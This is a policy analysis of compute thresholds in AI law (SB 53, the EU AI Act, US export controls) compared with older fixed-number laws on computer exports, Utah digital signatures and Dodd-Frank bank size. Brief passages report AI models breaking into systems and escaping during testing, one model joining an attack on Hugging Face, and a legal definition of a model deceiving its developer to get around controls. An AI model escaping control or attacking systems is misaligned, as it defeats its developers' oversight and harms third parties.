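California's SB 53 is easier to put into effect than the EU Act because it mostly requires companies to publish information. Anthropic published a compliance framework shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, but it had been publishing safety policies since 2023. In such cases, the law changes the document's legal status more than its contents, since the attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for a violation if a company does not follow its framework.

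In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework called for. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Because companies write their own frameworks, unclear wording tends to favor them.

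The summer's incidents probably did not trigger California's reporting duty. The statute counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-ins injured nobody and began during tests.

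The compute threshold would exclude some incidents even if the definition were broader. SB 53 requires reports only on incidents involving frontier models, so if one of the Claude models below 10^26 operations caused a disaster, Anthropic would have no duty under this statute to report it.

Outsiders will learn little about the incidents companies reported until 2027, when the state's emergency services office begins publishing anonymized summaries. The delay also limits the evidence available to the officials who must advise the legislature on the definitions by 1 January.

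According to Huxiu's commentary, the American state laws regulate models earlier in their life than the EU does, since California counts later retraining and the Illinois law mentions development among its triggers. But the main disclosure duties begin when a company deploys a model, and the states regulate earlier stages mostly indirectly, through assessments of internal use and, in Illinois, outside audits.

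New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force, but the state has opened registration for large frontier developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Registration gives officials a list of companies to contact before the first incident report arrives, but the list is only modestly useful because the few developers that qualify are already well known.

### Washington acts without a threshold

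The fastest intervention of 2026 used export controls rather than any of these laws. Export controls are older powers to restrict which foreign buyers and users may get sensitive technology. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) recounts the episode. According to natoaktual.cz, a Czech news site summarizing Washington Post reporting, the temporary restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI were meant to prevent misuse by America's adversaries.

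An executive order from the same month had created a voluntary framework that let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But DW reported that OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's analysis concludes that the result was a licensing system in practice.

The Commerce Department took two of the strongest models in the world off the market without a dedicated statute, and it did not need a compute threshold to pick them. In Brussels, by contrast, more than three months passed between the first requests for information and the reports of a planned investigation. The American case counts against the view that governments had to legislate early to be able to act at all.

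But the two governments were doing different things. Export-control law governs who gets a technology. It gives officials no obvious way to make a company assess its risks every year, report that a model has escaped, or explain what it has changed since. It has no counterpart to the Commission's October questions. The American approach also gave developers little idea of what would trigger or lift a restriction, as ARI complained in August.

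Government attention before release also did not prevent trouble afterward. GPT-5.6 came out in July, after the delay, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack that same month. But the attack happened during OpenAI's internal testing, with reduced safeguards, and a review of the public release might not have covered that testing.

### Which results needed the number

Compute thresholds were part of several of these episodes, but they mattered less than the surrounding law.

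| Result | Legal basis | Part played by the compute number |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright and data questions to more than 30 companies | EU duties for all general-purpose models | None at 10^25 |
| Safety questions, OpenAI's incident report, and the questions about escapes | EU duties for systemic-risk models | Made coverage of the leading models almost automatic; a capability test would very probably have covered them too |
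| Safety frameworks in California | SB 53 | Written into the definition, but almost any test aimed at leading developers would have covered the same companies |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Export controls | None |

The second row is the closest call. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models are clearly among the most advanced, so the Commission would have won that argument under the capability test alone. But it would have had to win it separately for each model, while lawyers were already contesting whether the Act covers testing. The compute threshold settled one question in advance, which was useful while others were in dispute. Almost any clear rule, such as a list of companies or a spending test, would have had the same benefit, and so would a threshold of 10^24 instead of 10^25.

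Advance notice is the only result for which the Commission needs a measure like compute, which a company can calculate before training. Erben and colleagues estimated that a developer knows with reasonable certainty one to three weeks before the final pretraining run that a model will pass the threshold. They proposed an initial notification once the company has finalized its allocation of compute, typically three to four weeks before training, followed by fuller ones when training ends and when the model is finished. They warned that the first notification would be of limited use for judging risk, since there would be no model to test yet. Its main value would be to let the AI Office prepare its staff and testing equipment. Whether the office has used any notification this way is confidential, so this benefit is the hardest for outsiders to assess.

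## Earlier laws that fixed a technical number or method

The AI laws are too new to show how long an outdated criterion lasts or how much damage it does. Three older American laws offer more evidence. In the 1990s and in 2010, legislators wrote into law a computer speed, a method of signing electronic documents and a bank size. A later legislature or administration replaced each one within about eleven years.

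### The speed limit on exported computers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of fast computers to the Soviet bloc, partly because engineers use them to design nuclear weapons. The United States later kept controls on sales to countries such as Russia, China, India and Pakistan. Officials ranked machines by composite theoretical performance, a formula that estimates how many operations a computer could do each second under ideal conditions. The unit was a million theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The AI laws count total operations rather than speed, but MTOPS was a similar kind of proxy. A higher figure meant more raw power but not necessarily better performance on a given task, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress.

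The limits rose quickly. The early figures in the table come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers, and the later rows give the limits for the third tier, which included Russia, China and India.

| Announced | Speed above which a sale needed a license (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
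| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| October 1995, in force January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in six years, or about 1.7-fold a year on average. It stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then changed five times in the next two and a half years.

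The 1996 limits came largely from a Stanford University study of which computers the government could still hope to control. It concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already sold worldwide and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would soon be common. The civilian limit was therefore based on the market rather than on an estimate of danger, much as the 10^25 threshold was based on GPT-4. GAO found that the study lacked empirical evidence for its conclusions, and officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers.

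In 1997 it came out that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained 17 American computers illegally. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million. Congress reacted by writing the 2,000 figure into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998. A company that wanted to sell a faster computer to a third-tier country had to notify the Commerce Department. If any of five senior officials objected in writing within ten days, the company needed a license.

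The President could raise the figure, but only after sending Congress a report on which other countries sold such computers, all potential military uses of the computers, and the effect on national security. The new figure could not take effect until 180 days after the report, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that companies sent 938 notices under this duty between February 1998 and March 1999. Officials objected to 101 of them, about one in nine, mostly because they suspected a military buyer. Of the resulting license applications, they approved 16 and denied six. They returned the other 79 without a decision, which in practice blocked the sales. Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had already received fast American computers without a license. Some companies responded by offering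 a machine just below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

Those 938 notices amount to about 16 a week. A Commerce official had told Congress to expect about two a week, according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. Some of the extra notices were probably for ordinary business machines that exceeded the threshold.

### When desktop computers passed the limit

By October 1999 a single processor could exceed 2,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a second report from that year, lists manufacturers' estimates of 2,130 MTOPS for a new AMD chip and 2,469 for a Motorola chip. Apple used the Motorola chip in a desktop Mac and used the export limit as a selling point in its advertising.

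In *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*, President Clinton (1999) explained that an inexpensive desktop could now do the work of a supercomputer that had once filled a room. He decided that July to raise the notification figure to 6,500 but had to wait six months for the change to take effect, and he asked Congress to shorten the wait to one month. In October 2000 Congress cut it to 60 days.

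Even so, the updates kept coming late. In August 2000 Clinton set the limit at 28,000, just above the performance of an eight-processor machine that manufacturers expected to sell widely in early 2001. The notification figure was due to rise to the same level on 26 February 2001, but six weeks before that date he announced that both would rise to 85,000.

The act also required the Commerce Department to inspect every computer above the threshold after delivery. In the first year it completed 104 of 390 inspections. Almost two-thirds of the rest were in China, which had not allowed such visits until June 1998. Inspectors found two computers that a distributor had apparently resold to a military user. But McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by January 2002 the backlog was about 700 inspections and included computers no longer fast enough to need any control.

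Buyers could get around the limit by linking ordinary computers into a cluster, which divides a calculation among them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters built from freely available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. An Indian computing center on the American list of suspect buyers advertised its own cluster design. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory cautioned that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer maker's software does automatically.

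The limit therefore covered desktops but missed clusters. An AI compute threshold can similarly miss a small model that reaches a large one's ability by another method.

### Changing the measure

Raising a limit is easier than replacing the measure it uses. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that the Stanford study had called MTOPS a poor basis for export control in 1995. In December 1997, government and industry experts found that MTOPS misjudged the performance of some machines by a factor of two. GAO concluded in 2000 that the measure was outdated and invalid.

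The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (January 2001) conceded that there was no longer an effective way to control computer hardware. The Clinton administration wanted to drop most of the controls, but the 1997 act still required it to use MTOPS, so it asked Congress to repeal the notification rules and waiting periods. The House rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

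The measure finally changed in April 2006. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained the reasons in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The old formula counted the low-precision arithmetic that cheap chips do for sound and video, which could double a machine's score without making it better at science. It also ranked clusters of cheap processors alongside vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and which mattered more for weapons work. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, is roughly

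APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × S

where V is the combined peak speed of a machine's vector processors and S that of its other processors, both in trillions of high-precision operations per second. The limit was 0.75, which an ordinary cluster reaches at 2.5 trillion operations per second and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion.

The 1997 act mentioned only composite theoretical performance, and McLoughlin and Fergusson thought that a new measure might need approval from Congress. The administration instead treated the new measure as a new level, sent Congress the usual report on 3 February, and put the rule into effect 80 days later. This precedent mildly supports the view that the European Commission could replace compute with another test.

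The new limit was no better documented than the old one. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) could not establish why officials had chosen 0.75 over the other levels they considered. Of the 29 computers the Commerce Department had licensed under extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would have needed no license under the new limit.

Some outdated numbers remained in the rules. The bureau admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" a figure of 500 MTOPS in its rules on license processing while raising the main limit several times. Another provision still used 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a chip from 1985. Congress's reporting rule also remained in place. In 2010 an internationally agreed increase had to wait for a presidential report, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements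 Implementation* (2010), and President Obama sent another report before an increase in 2012.

The harm done by these export thresholds is hard to estimate. Computer makers complained of lost sales, but in 2004 China bought only 3 percent of American exports of computers and components, though that share might have been higher without the controls. A separate rule limited the security damage from a badly set threshold by letting officials block the sale of a computer of any speed if they suspected that the buyer would use it for weapons. Officials could use that rule only if they knew about the sale, just as the Commission can designate a small AI model only if it knows about the model.

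### Utah's prescribed signature

In 1995 Utah became the first government in the world to pass a comprehensive digital signature law, according to the Deseret News' *Utah Law Making Digital Waves Around World*. The Utah Digital Signature Act prescribed public-key cryptography. Each signer has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The signer's software condenses the document into a short code and transforms that code with the private key. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed the document and that its text hasn't changed since.

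The check does not show who holds the private key. Utah therefore licensed certification authorities, companies that would confirm a person's identity and issue a certificate linking that person to a public key. A document with such a signature was as binding as signed paper.

Legislators had a sensible reason to name one method. In 1995 nobody could be sure which electronic signatures a court would accept, and public-key cryptography was the best-understood way to prove who had signed a document. Certification authorities also needed to know their liability before investing. A vague law would have left both questions to judges, perhaps for years. The act gave a guaranteed status only to public-key signatures, but it did not forbid other kinds.

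Supporters expected a busy market for certifying signatures. Danielson, whom Government Technology interviewed, imagined national banks certifying high-value signatures for a high fee while a corner body shop handled small ones. Other governments and large companies asked Utah for advice. FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation* notes that much of the later legislation elsewhere also had the state license certification authorities.

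Demand for certificates was low, and only a handful of companies ever became licensed authorities. Ordinary people shopped online by typing in a card number instead, and the card company usually covered the loss if something went wrong. Utah's original act had required a state agency to act as a certification authority. The Utah Legislature's *An Act Relating to Digital Signatures* (2000) made this optional by changing "shall" to "may".

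Congress took the opposite approach in June 2000 with the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act. Under the act, a court may not reject a signature or contract solely because it is electronic, and a signature can be any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with intent to sign. States may not displace the federal rule with one that favors a specific technology. Utah adopted a technology-neutral model law the same year, as many other states were doing.

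The 1995 act remained law for another six years. Utah's governor signed its repeal on 10 March 2006, according to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*. By then other parts of the state's code referred to digital signatures, and the repeal bill that the Utah Legislature considered amended a dozen other sections, including some on limited liability companies and controlled drugs.

The cryptography in Utah's law was sound, and every secure website now relies on public-key signatures and certification authorities. An expert review of the mathematics would have approved the bill, but the legislators misjudged who would use the technology and who would pay for it. Because the scheme was optional, the mistake wasted little more than the effort of people who drafted, copied or prepared for the law, and a state that waited until 2000 lost almost nothing.

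### The $50 billion bank

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, Congress wanted stricter rules for banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 applied such rules automatically to bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, with at least $50 billion in assets. The rules covered capital, borrowing, ready cash and risk management, and required each company to write a plan for its own orderly failure (Arnold & Porter, 2018). Total assets have much the same advantages as a threshold that training compute does. Every bank already reports them, outsiders can check them, and a larger bank can usually do more damage.

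The largest banks became much safer. Their common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, rose from about 5.5 percent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12.5 percent at the end of 2016. The act was only partly responsible, since the Federal Reserve had begun stress tests in 2009 and an international agreement also raised capital requirements. Little of the gain depended on the exact threshold, because one of $250 billion would also have covered these banks.

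Critics complained that the act burdened regional banks just above the line for no good reason. A regional bank that takes deposits and makes ordinary loans is much less dangerous than a trading firm of the same size. A single cutoff can also distort behavior near it, an effect that the Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* calls a "cliff". A bank with $48 billion in assets, for example, had a reason not to grow. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, came to think the line was too low.

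Better Markets, an advocacy group that favors strict financial regulation, replied in *Everything You Need to Know About the $50 Billion Threshold* that the Federal Reserve was already adjusting the rules to each bank's size and did not treat a $50 billion bank like a $2 trillion one. Heim and Koessler similarly defend compute thresholds as a first filter.

Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in May 2018. The vote was 67 to 31 in the Senate and 258 to 159 in the House, according to NYU, with a good number of Democrats in favor. Banks with $50 billion to $100 billion were exempted immediately. The rules later stopped applying automatically to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion, but the Federal Reserve could still apply most of them case by case. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service counted five domestic banks in the lower group and eleven in the upper group.

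The American economy grew by about 37 percent in current dollars between 2010 and 2018, so raising the $50 billion threshold in proportion would have brought it to about $69 billion. The remaining $180 billion of the increase reflected a different judgment about which banks were dangerous. Some proposals to change the 10^25 compute threshold likewise go beyond updating an old number and reflect a different judgment about which AI models are dangerous.

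### Whether the 2018 increase went too far

In 2023 three banks with assets between the old and new thresholds failed. In March customers of Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed. Signature Bank, with about $110 billion, failed two days later, and First Republic, with about $229 billion, failed in May.

Critics of the 2018 law had warned of something like this, and the Federal Reserve's review of the first failure supported them. It found that the looser rules adopted after 2018, and a less assertive style of supervision, had weakened oversight of the bank. It estimated that under the earlier liquidity rules, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the required reserve in December 2022. The review concluded that stricter rules would probably have made the bank more resilient, but did not claim that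 they would have saved it.

Defenders of the increase point out that Congress had let the Federal Reserve keep strict rules for a bank of that size. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and the official stress tests of the time mostly used scenarios with falling rates. Supervisors had also noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but were slow to make it fix them.

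The other two failures, of Signature and First Republic, are weaker evidence than they seem because neither bank had a holding company. The 2010 rules applied to holding companies, so even the $50 billion threshold would not have brought the two banks under most of those rules. Their coverage depended on a legal definition, much as the AI Act's coverage of internal models depends on what counts as placing a model on the market.

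The increase probably went too far for Silicon Valley Bank, which tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and needed closer attention than it got. It's much less clear that it did for the five banks under $100 billion.

### Comparing the three

| | Computer exports | Utah signatures | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law fixed | A speed of 2,000 MTOPS, and MTOPS as the measure | Public-key signatures with state-licensed authorities | $50 billion in assets |
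| Who could change it | President, after a report and a waiting period; for the measure, disputed | State legislature | Congress |
| Years until corrected | About 2 for the number, 8 for the measure | 5 until a neutral law, 11 until repeal | 8 |
| Harm from the misfit | Checks on ordinary machines; clusters escaped | Wasted effort | Costs for about 16 mid-sized banks; after the change, perhaps a weaker Silicon Valley Bank |
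| Benefit meanwhile | Officials stopped dozens of suspect sales | Very little | Safer large banks, mostly independent of the exact line |

The export controls show the widest gap between how quickly a number was changed and how quickly anything else was. The White House counted six revisions to the number between 1993 and January 2001, or about three every four years, whereas the European Commission has not yet changed its 10^25 threshold. Replacing the export controls' measure, repealing Utah's method and raising the bank threshold took about 27 years in total, which implies a yearly chance of correction of 0.11. If the neutral law of 2000 counts as Utah's correction, the chance is 0.14. Both are below the break-even value of 0.18 in the hypothetical example of legislating early.

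Three cases are weak evidence, and the choice of cases biases that estimate in both directions. These laws are well known because they went wrong or caused a fight, and a threshold that worked well would have drawn fewer audits. But all three were eventually corrected, so the sample leaves out laws that never were. American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 from the early 1970s, and the figure stayed the same for more than half a century while prices rose several-fold. Including a few thresholds like that one would lower the estimate a good deal.

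The cases also do not show what would have happened if legislators had waited. Utah comes closest, because most other states waited and did fine. But Utah was trying to create a market and Congress in 2010 was responding to a recent crisis, whereas legislators working on AI in 2023 were worried about harms that mostly had not happened yet.

The largest difference is speed. The limit on computers roughly doubled every year between 1992 and 2002. At that rate, it would grow about 250-fold in the eight years it took to replace MTOPS. The effective compute of the largest AI models grows that much in a little over two years on the trend of about 13-fold a year, or perhaps in three or more now that the largest runs have fallen behind that trend. Even at the slower pace, a correction that took eight years would come several technological generations too late.
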